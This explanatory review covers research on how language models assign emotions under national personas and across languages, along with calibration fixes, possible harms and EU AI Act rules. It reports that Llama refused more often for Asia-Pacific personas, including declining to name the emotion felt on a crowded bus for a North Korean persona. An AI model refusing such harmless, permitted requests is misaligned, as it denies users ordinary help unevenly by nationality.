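The study with the most nationalities is *From Anger to Joy* (Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur et al., 2025). (Kamruzzaman also led the study of race and photographs.) *From Anger to Joy* assigned four fairly small models, including GPT-4o-mini, personas from 110 countries, 22 in each of the United Nations' five regional groups. Under each persona, the models had to name the main emotion "you" would feel in each of 7,665 events. These came from ISEAR, a survey in which about 3,000 people, mostly students, described times when they had felt joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. With three wordings of the persona prompt, the study collected about ten million answers.

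For one event, a big fight with one's parents, Google's Gemma 2 answered "anger" when asked to respond as an American and "sadness" when asked to respond as a Zambian. Overall, the models attributed shame more often to people from the Asia-Pacific group; fear, joy and disappointment to Africans; embarrassment and regret to Western Europeans; and frustration and disgust to Eastern Europeans. Most of these differences were statistically significant, but with so many answers, even small differences can be.

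All four models linked fear with African personas. The results for frustration varied more by model, with Mistral assigning it more often to Eastern European personas and Llama to Latin American ones.

Kamruzzaman and colleagues warn that such patterns reinforce stereotypes. This is plausible because every persona faced the same events, but ISEAR can't show whether the patterns are false. The survey asked respondents to describe an event for each emotion, so it contains about as many events for shame as for joy and doesn't measure how often people in a country feel ashamed. It also covers only 16 countries. Research on shame in East Asia can't be used to test the patterns either, because the Asia-Pacific group includes Saudi Arabia as well as North Korea.

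The models' split between "shame" for Asia and "embarrassment" for Western Europe is odd, because Japanese and Chinese speakers in CEDAR chose embarrassment more often than English speakers did. The models may use a harsher word for a similar feeling when the person is Asian, but CEDAR can't confirm this because its list of labels doesn't include shame.

The models' explanations contain clearer stereotypes. Asked about a heated discussion with a spouse over a new house, Llama 3.2 gave "shame" when answering as a Chinese person and cited Confucian values of family unity. Answering as an Indian, it gave "frustration" and explained both that heated discussions would be common in India and that keeping the peace is most important there. Answering as an American, it gave "anxiety" and mentioned only worries about the relationship. These explanations may not show what produced the answers, but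 they would still mislead readers about India and China.

Llama also refused more often for Asia-Pacific personas (6.0% of answers) than for those from other regions (3.3% to 3.8%). For a North Korean persona, it refused even to name the emotion felt when getting into a crowded bus.

For the 16 countries with human data, Kamruzzaman and colleagues then restricted the answers to ISEAR's seven emotions and compared them with what the writers had felt. The models recognised 85% to 98% of joyful events across countries, but only 20% of shameful events from Australia and the United States and 65% of those from Malawi. They recognised 34% of shameful events from China, below the 16-country average of 39%. So even if models associate Asian people with shame, they can miss most of the events that made Chinese people ashamed.

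Adding the person's gender to the prompt produced suspiciously regular results. For men, accuracy fell by exactly three points on joy in 15 of the 16 countries and rose by exactly five points on anger in 15 of the 16. Changes measured on separate sets of events would normally vary more, so the figures need checking before anyone relies on them.

### Whose event and whose judgement?

The gaps between countries in that comparison could come from the personas or the events, since both changed from one country to the next. To separate the two, Turdubaeva and Lee took 350 ISEAR events from each of 15 countries, 50 per emotion, and had six models label every event once as a person from each country. An event from Sweden, for example, got labels from a Swedish persona, an Indian one and 13 others.

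The event's country of origin affected accuracy far more than the persona did. GPT-4o's average accuracy ranged from 72% to 75% across personas, but from 62% for Chinese events to 80% for Austrian and Malawian ones.

Matching the persona to the event hardly helped. Averaged over the 15 countries, GPT-4o's accuracy was about 74% whether or not the persona came from the event's own country, with a difference of roughly 0.2 points. China was the main exception. On Chinese events, GPT-4o scored 67% with the Chinese persona and averaged 62% with the others, a difference of about 17 events. Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek also did better than average with the Chinese persona, while Mistral did slightly worse. Alibaba's Qwen, a Chinese model, had its lowest score on Chinese events when using the Chinese persona.

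A model's answers can differ between personas even when its accuracy is similar. Turdubaeva and Lee report that models answered "shame" more often when given a Chinese persona than when given other personas. GPT-4o uses "shame" too rarely overall, so a persona that made it use the word more often could improve its totals without adding any information about China.

The models differ from one another much more clearly. Because every emotion has the same number of events, the no-preference baseline is 1 for each label. These are the prediction ratios, calculated from the published precision and recall and averaged over all personas:

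| Model | sadness | shame | guilt | anger | disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.59 | 0.72 | 1.16 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.53 | 0.65 | 1.24 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.03 | 1.61 | 0.60 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.70 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 1.10 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.44 | 0.44 | 1.11 | 0.51 | 0.44 |

GPT-4o prefers "guilt" to "shame", and Claude prefers "shame" to "guilt", whatever nationality the prompt states. Because one theory holds that individualist societies emphasise guilt and collectivist societies emphasise shame, a reader could mistake Claude for the more collectivist model. All six models underuse "disgust", and most use "sadness" in place of other unpleasant emotions.

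One weakness of the study is that it always treats what the writer felt as the correct answer, even when the persona comes from another country. A Chinese student was angry that South Korea had won more gold medals than China, and GPT-4o answered "joy" when playing an American, an Australian, a Bulgarian, a Dutch person and an Indian. That isn't what the student felt, but it isn't obviously wrong about how an Indian would react, and no Indians labelled the event. Only the same-country scores compare a persona with people of its own nationality.

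Some differences between personas are also probably artefacts. The models often gave answers outside the list of seven labels, and for certain nationalities they answered in the local language instead of English. Gemini scored 68% with the Spanish persona, its lowest result and four points below its average, and answers in Spanish may explain some of the gap. They would also help explain why its F1 score for that persona is only 0.08, if that score is an average over every label Gemini gave, because each label outside the list would add a zero.

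### A survey of 598 people

A fairer test is to ask people and models the same questions. For *Emotionally Expressive Interdependence in Latin America*, Salvador, Carlier and colleagues (2020) surveyed people in Mexico and Chile, as well as European Americans in the United States. Bhattacharyya and colleagues repeated this part of the survey with six models in April 2026.

The 598 participants imagined four situations: doing well in an exam, doing badly, and hearing good or bad news about friends and family. For each situation, they rated from 1 to 6 how strongly they would express 12 emotions. Four were basic (happy, unhappy, calm and elated). The other eight were social, four of them engaging in Kitayama's sense (closeness, friendliness, shame and guilt) and four disengaging (pride, self-esteem, anger and frustration). The models answered each question 190 times per persona.

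Latin Americans expressed engaging emotions more strongly than disengaging ones, and European Americans did the opposite. All six models rated engaging emotions higher for both groups, so they failed to reproduce the European American pattern.

This reversal seems to come from an error in the relative sizes of two differences. For pleasant emotions, people in both groups expressed closeness and friendliness more than pride and self-esteem. The European Americans' overall preference for disengaging emotions must therefore come from the unpleasant ones, where anger and frustration outweighed shame and guilt. All six models reproduced the pattern for pleasant emotions, and all but Mistral reproduced it for unpleasant ones. But in the models the difference was larger for pleasant emotions than for unpleasant ones, so engaging emotions came out ahead overall. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest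 that training models to be agreeable may have caused this.

Other human data make the models' picture of Americans more plausible. *Sino-India difference in collectivism and its association with cultural heritage concerning argumentation* measured how far people lean towards feeling engaging emotions. Chinese participants averaged 1.38, Americans 0.63 and Indians 0.19. A score above zero appears to mean more engaging than disengaging emotions, so the Americans seem to have felt more engaging ones, even if the European Americans in the other survey expressed more disengaging ones. A model that assigned engaging emotions to every country with a reputation for collectivism would rank India above the United States, the reverse of what these participants reported.

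#### A mistake in the classification table

Bhattacharyya and colleagues class anger as engaging and guilt as disengaging in a table. This contradicts their own definitions and the original abstract, where Salvador and colleagues name guilt and shame as engaging emotions. *Cultural Differences in Emotion Suppression in Belgian and Japanese Couples* also classes guilt as engaging and anger as disengaging.

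The swap of two of the eight emotions is probably a misprint. The researchers reanalysed the human answers and recovered all the original findings, which would be surprising if the swap were in their analysis. If it was, the results for unpleasant emotions and the overall comparison would be unreliable, but the results for pleasant emotions would still stand.

#### Too little variety

The models' answers also varied much less than people's. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured variety as the effective number of points used on the six-point scale,

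N = exp(−Σ p·ln p)

where p is the share of answers at each point. N is 6 if all six ratings are equally common and 1 if every answer is the same. People averaged 4.9 in the United States and 5.3 in Mexico and Chile, while the models averaged 2.8, 3.3 and 3.2. For a European American who had done badly in a test, every model gave all the pleasant social emotions the same rating in every run.

Ratings by models from different companies also correlated more strongly with each other (0.72 on average) than with human ratings (0.47 on average).

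The models' answers varied less than people's partly because of the method. The American participants were 198 adults of different ages and backgrounds, whereas the models got the same few lines about "a white American person" each time. One American answering the same question 190 times wouldn't vary much either. Raising the temperature, which makes output more random, made Qwen3's answers far more varied, but they then matched fewer of the human findings.

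#### Spanish prompts and direct comparisons

The Latin American personas got Spanish prompts and the European American persona got English ones, as in the human survey, so nationality and language changed together. When the researchers switched the Latin American personas to English, all six models matched the human findings better. On a scale from −8 to 8, with a point for each finding matched and a point off for each one reversed, their totals rose by one to four points. (The printed totals for Phi 4 and Qwen3 don't add up, but both models improved either way.)

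In another test, entirely in English, the models chose which of two emotions a person would express more strongly. The table shows how often they chose the engaging one:

| Model | As a Latin American | As a European American |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's small model | 60.7% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.7% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.6% | 54.4% |
| Phi 4 | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.0% | 57.0% |
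| Qwen3 32B | 96.7% | 69.0% |

Bhattacharyya and colleagues count five of the six models as wrong about European Americans because those models chose the engaging emotion for them more than half the time. But five of the six also chose it more often for Latin Americans than for European Americans, so they got the direction of the difference right. Qwen3's 97% looks like an exaggeration, though nobody gave people the same forced choice, so there is no human figure to compare it with.

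The earlier *Analyzing Cultural Representations of Emotions in LLMs Through Mixed Emotion Survey* (Dudy, Ahmad and colleagues, 2024) compared models with human data on how Japanese and American people express mixed emotions. According to Bhattacharyya and colleagues, those models didn't fully match people either.

### Does a persona prompt invite caricature?

One prompt in *From Anger to Joy* tells the model to stay "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", but the only identity given is a country. A human actor with the same instruction might well fall back on clichés. Critics could therefore object that such tests show how a model portrays a Kenyan, not how it would label a complaint from a Kenyan customer.

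The survey results give this objection some support. The national differences depended on how the researchers asked, so neither question format reveals a fixed belief about the two groups. When rating one persona at a time, Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi rated European Americans as more expressive than Latin Americans, the reverse of the human result. When asked which of the two would be more expressive, they chose the Latin American in 86%, 82% and 54% of cases. Qwen3 rated Latin Americans as more expressive, but chose them in only 2% of direct comparisons.

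But a persona prompt doesn't always produce a caricature. Turdubaeva and Lee's personas changed GPT-4o's average accuracy by at most three points, and Belay and colleagues' milder prompt, "You live in [country]", also had little effect on most models.

Nationality can also come up in an ordinary conversation without role-play, such as when users mention where they live. Turdubaeva and Lee recommend that systems infer a user's background from location, native language and writing style, and add it to the prompt or persona. They don't show that any product already does this for emotion labels. If one did, its users would get something close to a persona prompt without asking for it.

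When the researchers told DeepSeek which country each event came from, its average accuracy for a country's events changed by no more than about one point, which suggests that this information does little to improve accuracy.

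## Which corrections work, and what do they show about the cause?

Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on labels from the people concerned, improves its accuracy far more than simpler corrections do. But it is weak evidence about the cause, because it can teach the model cultural knowledge, label frequencies and the annotators' habits all at once. Simpler corrections are better tests of the cause. For example, if changing only how often a model uses each label removes its errors, the model wasn't missing any knowledge of the culture. On ArtECulture's artworks, label frequencies may explain much of one model's shortfall with Chinese viewers, but apparently none of its shortfall with Arabic viewers.

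### Dividing out the label prior

If a model favours some labels before it reads the scene, one can correct for this in three steps:

1. Run the prompt with an empty scene and record the probability of each label. This estimates the label prior.
2. Divide the model's probabilities for the real scene by the prior.
3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model gives the same probabilities for a scene in Japanese and in Swahili, but has a different prior in each language. (The numbers are invented.)

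| | happiness | embarrassment | surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities, both languages | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Prior in Japanese | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Divided by the Japanese prior | 0.83 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| **Corrected, Japanese** | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Prior in Swahili | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Divided by the Swahili prior | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| **Corrected, Swahili** | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

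The correction changes the model's Japanese answer from happiness to embarrassment, because reading the scene doubled the probability of embarrassment. The Swahili answer is still happiness, and the model has learned nothing new about either culture.

*Calibrate Before Use* (2021) describes contextual calibration, which corrects for a model's prior preference for certain labels. It estimates this prior by averaging the model's label probabilities over three empty inputs ("N/A", a mask symbol and a blank), so it needs no labelled data. Researchers would have to estimate the prior again for every language.

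An empty input can give a misleading estimate of the model's prior. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which a model judges whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in both places, the model leans towards yes because the two texts match. Emotion prompts could have a similar problem. A scene in which nothing happens may sound calm, so the model might give "contentment" a high prior, and dividing by that prior would make an already underused label even rarer. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the test texts and averages over many such strings. This method still needs no labels, but it does need texts in the right language.

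Both methods need a probability for every label, but some models return only text. Tasks with several labels per text are even harder to correct because, as Chochlakis and colleagues point out, there is no obvious way to rescale the probabilities. A model's prior also shifts with the examples in the prompt, so there may be no single prior to divide out.

### Aiming for the local mix of labels

Dividing out the prior treats all labels as equally likely, but people don't use them equally often. Statisticians have a standard correction for a classifier that moves to a place where the classes have different frequencies:

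corrected probability ∝ model's probability × new frequency / old frequency

The old frequencies normally come from the training data. Nobody knows them for a chatbot's emotion labels, so a correction has to use the estimated prior instead. The new frequencies usually come from a labelled sample. Measuring the 28% prevalence of embarrassment in CEDAR's Japanese text scenes to within five percentage points would take about 310 labelled scenes, or 1,550 judgements if five people judge each scene.

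Using the frequencies of the three labels in CEDAR's text scenes raises the probability of embarrassment in the Japanese example from 0.55 to 0.79 and that of happiness in the Swahili example from 0.42 to 0.62.

This correction can make a model repeat the most common answer. Embarrassment is 2.5 times as common as happiness in the Japanese scenes, so the model answers "happiness" only when a scene points to it more than 2.5 times as strongly as to embarrassment. If the model understands Japanese poorly, few scenes will. A model that always answered "embarrassment" would be 28% accurate, more than twice MiniCPM-V-4.5's score on those scenes (13%) and close to Claude Sonnet 4.5's (30%). But its prediction ratio would be 3.6 for embarrassment and 0 for everything else, so the correction would have raised accuracy while making the skew worse. Picking each answer at random according to the corrected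 probabilities would keep the totals closer to people's but reduce accuracy somewhat.

The correction also assumes that the scenes behind each label are alike in both places. This assumption fails in CEDAR, where every language has the same scenes but some of their labels differ. Japanese speakers chose embarrassment for 183 more scenes than Swahili speakers did, so at least 183 scenes have different gold labels in the two languages. Multiplying the probability of embarrassment by the same factor everywhere doesn't identify those scenes. To do that, the model would need to know how Japanese speakers react to particular situations, and any errors left after the correction would roughly measure how much of this knowledge it lacks.

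Nobody seems to have published this test on CEDAR. The closest evidence comes from Inoshita and colleagues, who compared models with every human vote on 2,000 English Reddit comments. They used the human labels on four fifths of the comments to correct the models' answers on the rest. Their simplest method subtracts a model's average surplus over the human votes for each label, then rescales. It reduced the divergence from the human votes by 11% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but increased it by 7.5% for Qwen3-8B, whose label totals were already the closest to people's.

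Isotonic regression, which fits a separate curve for each label to convert the model's rate into the human rate, achieved 12% to 14% for the first three models, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap between them and RoBERTa, the small model trained on comments from the same collection. If RoBERTa's training data included some of the 2,000 comments, the true gap is smaller. Most of the divergence in this test therefore seems to come from something other than the label totals.

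### Looking up what a moon means

Chen and colleagues tried to supply the missing knowledge directly, with their notes on what viewers associate with things in pictures. They made the notes in four steps:

1. Gemini 3.5 Flash listed the notable things in each training picture, such as "full moon" or "crane".
2. For each thing and each culture, the researchers found the most common gold label among the pictures that contained it.
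3. Gemini wrote reasons why viewers from that culture would feel that emotion.
4. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 guessed the emotion from the reasons alone, and native speakers reviewed every note on which either model guessed wrong.

The system uses 8,439 notes, about 2,800 per culture. When a model labels a new picture, it first lists the things it detects. The system then looks up the target culture's note on each thing, or on something similar if there is no exact match, and adds these notes to the prompt.

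The method leaves the model unchanged, so it also works with closed models such as GPT-5.5. But extending it to a new language would take a lot of labelling, because the notes come from the labels of about 5,400 artworks. The last step checks that a reason fits the emotion, but not that any viewer had that reason.

The notes raised overall accuracy for all 16 models. The average gain was 2 points for English viewers, 18 for Chinese and 5 for Arabic. Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the 11 open models on the same training pictures. These are the average accuracies of those 11:

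| | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 56% | 41% | 34% |
| With notes | 58% | 60% | 39% |
| Fine-tuned | 66% | 76% | 60% |

Fine-tuning added 10 points in English. The researchers take this small gain as a sign that the models had already learned English speakers' reactions, but it shows that the models still had plenty to learn in English too.

### What random notes can do

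Testing Qwen3.6-27B with random notes helps separate the effect of knowledge from that of label frequencies. The researchers also tried notes on the same topics for the wrong culture, and a version without notes in which the model had to reason step by step from what it already knew.

| | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 57.58% | 38.73% | 38.00% |
| Own reasoning | 55.67% | 47.57% | 33.28% |
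| Random notes | 57.58% | 55.08% | 35.49% |
| Relevant notes, wrong culture | 54.93% | 53.61% | 41.68% |
| Relevant notes, right culture | 58.76% | 63.92% | 44.18% |

For Chinese viewers, the right notes added 25.2 points and random notes added 16.4, so about 65% of the gain required no relevant knowledge. Random notes clearly didn't help for Arabic viewers, although the drop there was only 17 of the 679 test pictures and could be chance.

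Relevant notes did better than random ones by 8.8 points for Chinese viewers and 8.7 for Arabic viewers. The total gain was still much larger for Chinese viewers because random notes also helped for them, but not for Arabic viewers.

The researchers' explanation, a shift towards the test's usual mix of emotions, fits the Chinese result well. Step-by-step reasoning raised Chinese accuracy by 8.8 points, and switching to English prompts raised it by 10.9. Neither change gives the model new information about Chinese viewers, so something other than missing knowledge must have been lowering the score.

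The Arabic result is harder to explain this way, because random notes should push the answers towards the usual Arabic mix of emotions too. Perhaps the model's Arabic totals were already about right. Or, because each note gives only the most common emotion for a thing, a random handful may make common emotions look more common than they are. This would help where one emotion dominates the gold labels and hurt where the labels are more varied.

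Label counts for each culture would help settle this, but the main paper doesn't give them. The published agreement figures imply only that the most common label makes up between 29% and 54% of the gold labels for all three groups combined. Its share could well be higher among Chinese viewers, and a program that always chose that label might then match the 55% the model reached with random notes. In a cleaner experiment, researchers would tell the model how often each group chooses each emotion, without mentioning anything in the pictures, and count its labels before and after.

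For Arabic viewers, most of the benefit over random notes came from associations that the cultures share. Notes on the right things but for the wrong culture did 6.2 points better than random notes, and switching to the right culture added only another 2.5. For Chinese viewers, the right culture's notes did 10.3 points better than the wrong culture's. Chen and colleagues credit this difference to culture-specific knowledge, which probably explains some of it. But notes for the wrong culture also bring that culture's mix of labels, so part of the difference could again come from label frequencies.

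### What does fine-tuning teach?

Fine-tuning raised the share of Chinese labels that the 11 open models matched from between 17% and 54% to between 74% and 77%. Scores on Chinese labels went from 15 points below English to 10 points above, so the low initial scores can't be because Chinese viewers' reactions are inherently harder to predict.

The models may have partly learned the habits of particular annotators. Most of the artworks and their labels come from an older collection, described in *ArtELingo* (Mohamed, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2022). It has about 426,000 Chinese annotations from 745 people, or some 570 each, while the English annotators averaged 67. Chen and colleagues split the data by picture, so the same person's labels can appear in both the training and test sets. This can't fully explain the results, because there were just as few Arabic annotators and their labels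 remained the hardest to predict.

Chen and colleagues ran a more convincing test with other people's labels, using both versions of Qwen3.6-27B on CEDAR's pictures without training either version on them. The last row shows the score a program would get by always answering "contentment".

| | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.50% | 13.75% | 27.75% |
| With notes | 37.50% | 23.25% | 36.25% |
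| Fine-tuned | 49.75% | 39.25% | 38.50% |
| *Always "contentment"* | 31.50% | 26.75% | 29.75% |

With the notes, the English score fell by 7 points and the Chinese score was below that of the one-word program. Fine-tuning helped in all three languages, which Chen and colleagues see as evidence that the model learned cultural knowledge it could use elsewhere.

That may be right, but the model could also have made its whole gain in Chinese simply by answering "contentment" more often. After fine-tuning, it matched 157 of the 400 Chinese labels, up from 55. Contentment is the gold label for 107 of these pictures. If the fine-tuned model got all of those right, it matched only 50 of the others, and the unchanged model could have matched that many. The model can't have learned from the artworks when Chinese speakers would feel embarrassed or relieved, because neither emotion is on ArtECulture's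 list.

Fine-tuning also made the models worse at explaining their answers. Claude Sonnet 5 rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how well it supported the emotion that viewers from the target culture would feel. The 11 models' average rating fell from 3.3 to 2.5. Their explanations shrank from 31 words to 15 and included remarks such as "the depiction of rocks and trees is very detailed".

Native speakers agreed with this rating. For Chinese, they preferred the unchanged model's explanation in 76% of comparisons and the fine-tuned model's in 13%, even though the fine-tuned model chose the right emotion about twice as often. With notes, explanations improved for Chinese and Arabic and stayed about the same for English.

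Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the training method. Each picture appeared several times, once with each annotator's explanation, so the safest output for the model to learn was a short sentence that would fit any of them. If they are right, the vague explanations don't show whether the model has cultural knowledge.

### Training on many languages

Another remedy is to train models on more languages from the start. Dai and colleagues note that accuracy varies less between languages for the Aya models, which were built for multilingual use, than for other models. They conclude that such training improves cross-cultural adaptability. But part of the difference arises because the two Aya-Vision models have no Swahili scores, and many other models do worst in Swahili. Without Swahili, the variance of Qwen3-Omni-Flash's text scores falls from 185 to about 55.

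On the text scenes, Aya-Vision-8B's scores still vary the least across the remaining six languages, with a variance of about 10, compared with 17 for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is more accurate in all six. On ArtECulture's artworks, Aya-Vision-8B's English score is 25 points above its Arabic score, a wider gap than most of the other models have.

A model can be about equally accurate across languages and still produce an unbalanced mix of labels. Aya-Vision-8B assigns "surprise" too often, and Aya-101's label totals on text are heavily skewed. Multilingual training may well help a model understand each language about equally well, but these models are still strongly biased toward some labels.

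Training on emotion labels in several languages has more direct support. Mohamed and colleagues trained small models to predict the emotion an annotator had chosen for a painting from the caption they had written about it. A model trained only on English captions predicted the correct emotion for about 35% of Arabic captions, compared with 56% for a model trained on Arabic. A model trained on English, Arabic and Chinese together did as well in each language as the model trained on that language alone.

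They also built a model with a shared core and a separate final layer for each language. For a caption about a woman without clothes, the English and Chinese layers predicted amusement, while the Arabic layer predicted disgust. One multilingual model can therefore learn to predict different reactions to the same text if it is trained on labels from each group.

### Predicting the whole spread of reactions

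All these corrections still produce a single label, which hides disagreement within a culture. A model can instead predict what share of people would choose each emotion. *What a Calibrated Probability Hides* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training small Qwen models to do this on ArtELingo's paintings, and measured how far their predictions diverged from all annotators' choices.

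Without training, the larger of the two models had a divergence of 0.45. Rewarding it for matching one person's choice reduced the divergence only to 0.38, because that reward favours the most common answer. Training it on the full spread of choices reduced the divergence to 0.16. Both methods used the same kind of labels, so the difference comes from what the training rewarded. A model that reports the spread can also keep its totals close to people's without having to repeat the most common answer.

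Li and colleagues then measured how much better the models predicted people's choices when given the annotators' language. Most methods achieved 2% or less of the improvement possible with the human labels. The researchers' own method, in which the model lists different ways of seeing a painting and predicts the emotions that go with each, achieved 6% to 7%. These figures are probably too low, because each painting has only a few annotations per language, so part of the "possible" improvement is noise. Still, the models seem to have learned far more about how people in general react to a painting than about how the language groups differ.

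In one example, a landscape with a ruined city, 80% of the Arabic-speaking annotators chose awe and all of the Chinese-speaking annotators chose contentment. The model correctly linked awe mainly to Arabic speakers, but predicted that only 41% of them would choose it. It also predicted that 37% of viewers would interpret the painting in a way that leads mostly to sadness, which nobody chose.

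## Whom could a skewed emotion label harm, and what does the law cover?

Skewed emotion labels could harm people whose distress goes unnoticed and people whom software wrongly marks as angry or ill. Speakers of some languages would face more of these errors than speakers of others. The European Union's AI Act restricts software that infers emotions from faces and voices, but its emotion recognition rules don't cover most analysis of written text.

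The studies described so far measured labels and did not follow what happened to anyone afterwards, so the harms discussed here are mostly inferred from how organisations could use the labels.

### An anger alert in two languages

Suppose a company's software labels customers' chat messages and alerts a supervisor whenever it answers "anger". Customers write 10,000 messages a day in each of two languages, and 500 of them are angry in each. The prediction ratio for anger is 0.6 in language A and 2.0 in language B. The ratio doesn't determine how many alerts are right, so suppose also that 80% of them are right in A and 40% in B. (All these numbers are invented.)

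| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Angry messages | 500 | 500 |
| Alerts | 300 | 1,000 |
| Correct alerts | 240 | 400 |
| False alerts | 60 | 600 |
| Angry messages missed | 260 | 100 |

The software misses 52% of the angry messages in A and 20% in B, but a calm message is ten times as likely to set off an alert in B as in A. Some of these errors follow from the ratios of alerts to angry messages alone. A and B each have 500 angry messages, so at least 500 of B's 1,000 alerts must be false, and A's 300 alerts must miss at least 200 angry messages.

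Which customers are harmed depends on what an alert does. If an alert brings a faster reply, angry customers in A lose out, and some calm customers in B get quicker service than they need. If it puts a warning on the customer's account, calm customers in B are worse off.

Over-prediction in one language can also harm speakers of the other. If supervisors can handle only half of the 1,300 alerts and choose at random, they will reach about 120 angry messages in A and 200 in B. About 77% of the alerts they handle will come from B, and most of those will be false.

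Skewed labels can also harm workers. Suppose a manager judges employees by how many of their customers' messages the software flags as angry. An employee who handles 500 messages in B would get 50 alerts and a colleague in A would get 15, although each dealt with 25 angry messages. The first would look bad at the job, and the second would get too little credit for handling difficult customers. If the software labelled the employees' own messages, over-predicting anger could lose them a promotion, while under-predicting it could hide a real grievance.

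### Measuring public opinion

In opinion research, the totals matter more than any single label. If the same messages were posts about a new tax, the software would report anger in 3% of posts in A and 10% in B, when the true figure is 5% in both. A government might conclude that speakers of B strongly oppose the tax and speakers of A mostly accept it. Complaints in A would then go unheard, while speakers of B could win a concession or get a reputation for hostility. Few of these speakers could spot the mistake, because they don't see the labels on their own posts.

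Analysts can correct the totals by dividing by the ratio (300/0.6 and 1,000/2.0 both give 500), but only while the true share of angry posts stays the same. Suppose anger doubles to 1,000 posts in each language, and the software mislabels the same shares of angry and calm posts as before. Its "anger" labels would rise by 79% in A, to 537, but by only 37% in B, to 1,368. Dividing B's new total by the old ratio would give 684 angry posts instead of 1,000.

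A better correction uses the share of angry posts that the software catches (r) and the share of calm posts that it wrongly flags (f):

true share = (reported share − f) / (r − f)

For B, r is 0.80 and f is 600/9,500, or 0.063, so a reported share of 13.68% gives the correct 10%. Analysts need a labelled sample in each language to estimate r and f, and a new sample if people start writing about different topics.

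### Depression ratings in English and Chinese

A mental-health screening tool could count how often someone's messages are labeled "sadness" or "fear" and recommend a check-up when the count passes a limit. Assigning these labels too rarely would leave some ill people without help, while assigning them too often would worry healthy people, perhaps put a mistaken note in their records, and take up clinicians' time.

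Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, tested a closely related judgement. They gave GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B about 1,000 social-media posts, in English and in Chinese translation, and asked them to rate each writer's depression as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. The instructions were in the same language as the posts.

| Rating | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
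|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 44.6% | 43.3% | 44.7% | 41.7% |
| Too low | 18.5% | 21.7% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| Too high | 36.9% | 35.0% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3 both underrated about three more posts per hundred in Chinese than in English. GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low in Chinese but not in English, and 11 in English but not in Chinese. For Qwen3, the figures were 46 and 17. In both languages, ratings were still more often too high than too low, so the average error was upward. But the downward shift in Chinese was largest for moderate and severe depression, where a missed case matters most.

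In another task, the models judged whether conversations about a person with mental-health difficulties stigmatised mental illness. GPT-4o identified 46.6% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 42.8% in Chinese, while Qwen3 identified 54.7% and 44.1%. Of the conversations they flagged, 93% to 94% were stigmatising. A moderation tool built on either model would therefore leave many stigmatising remarks in place in both languages, and more in Chinese.

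Xu and Hu also gave the models questionnaires about mental illness, and Chinese prompts generally produced more stigmatising answers. On a five-point scale of shame about seeking help, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English. Xu and Hu suggest that each language brings out attitudes found in the training texts written in it. That is plausible, but the study doesn't show that these attitudes caused the lower depression ratings.

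Translation might explain some of the difference, because the Chinese posts were DeepL translations of English originals. Machine translation can weaken the emotion in a text, as Qian and colleagues found for posts translated from Chinese into English. When Xu and Hu used Google's translations instead, Qwen3 still underrated more posts in Chinese than in English (33 against 10), but GPT-4o's gap shrank to 24 against 15, which could easily be chance. The correct ratings also came from the English data set, so the study can't show whether Chinese clinicians would have rated the posts lower too.

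### What counts as emotion recognition in EU law

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions "on the basis of their biometric data". These data come from technical processing of a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as face, voice or gait. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the definition covers software that infers emotions from how someone types, but not software that infers them from the content of written text. The Commission's example of excluded software is a program that judges the tone of an article, but the same reasoning should apply to a customer's complaint.

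The chat alert would therefore not count as emotion recognition, but an alert based on customers' voices during phone calls would. If the software labelled only a written transcript of the call, it probably wouldn't count.

The Act's examples of emotions include embarrassment, surprise and amusement, but it treats pain, one of CEDAR's fourteen labels, as a physical state. A system that detects a smile is doing emotion recognition only if it also infers an emotion, such as happiness.

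Recital 44 of the Act's preamble expresses "serious concerns" about the scientific basis of these systems, particularly because emotional expression varies considerably between cultures and situations. That concern applies at least as strongly to text, since people from different cultures agree less about situations than about faces, yet the definition covers faces and omits written accounts of situations. But the recital also objects that emotion recognition can be intrusive. This is a better reason to single out biometric data, because people can usually control what they write more easily than how their face or voice reacts.

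### Bans, duties and dates

These are the main rules on emotion recognition as of December 2026:

| Rule | Scope | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to inform people | Permitted emotion recognition systems | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties | Permitted emotion recognition systems | 2 December 2027 |

Under the ban, a call centre may not use webcams or voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but it may track its customers' anger, for instance to help employees cope. The ban also protects job applicants. The European Commission allows emotion recognition for an employee's personal training if the results aren't shared with human resources and don't affect the person's job. The ban might not apply to an employer who ranked staff by the anger in their customers' voices, because the employer would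 be inferring the customers' emotions, even though errors would harm the workers.

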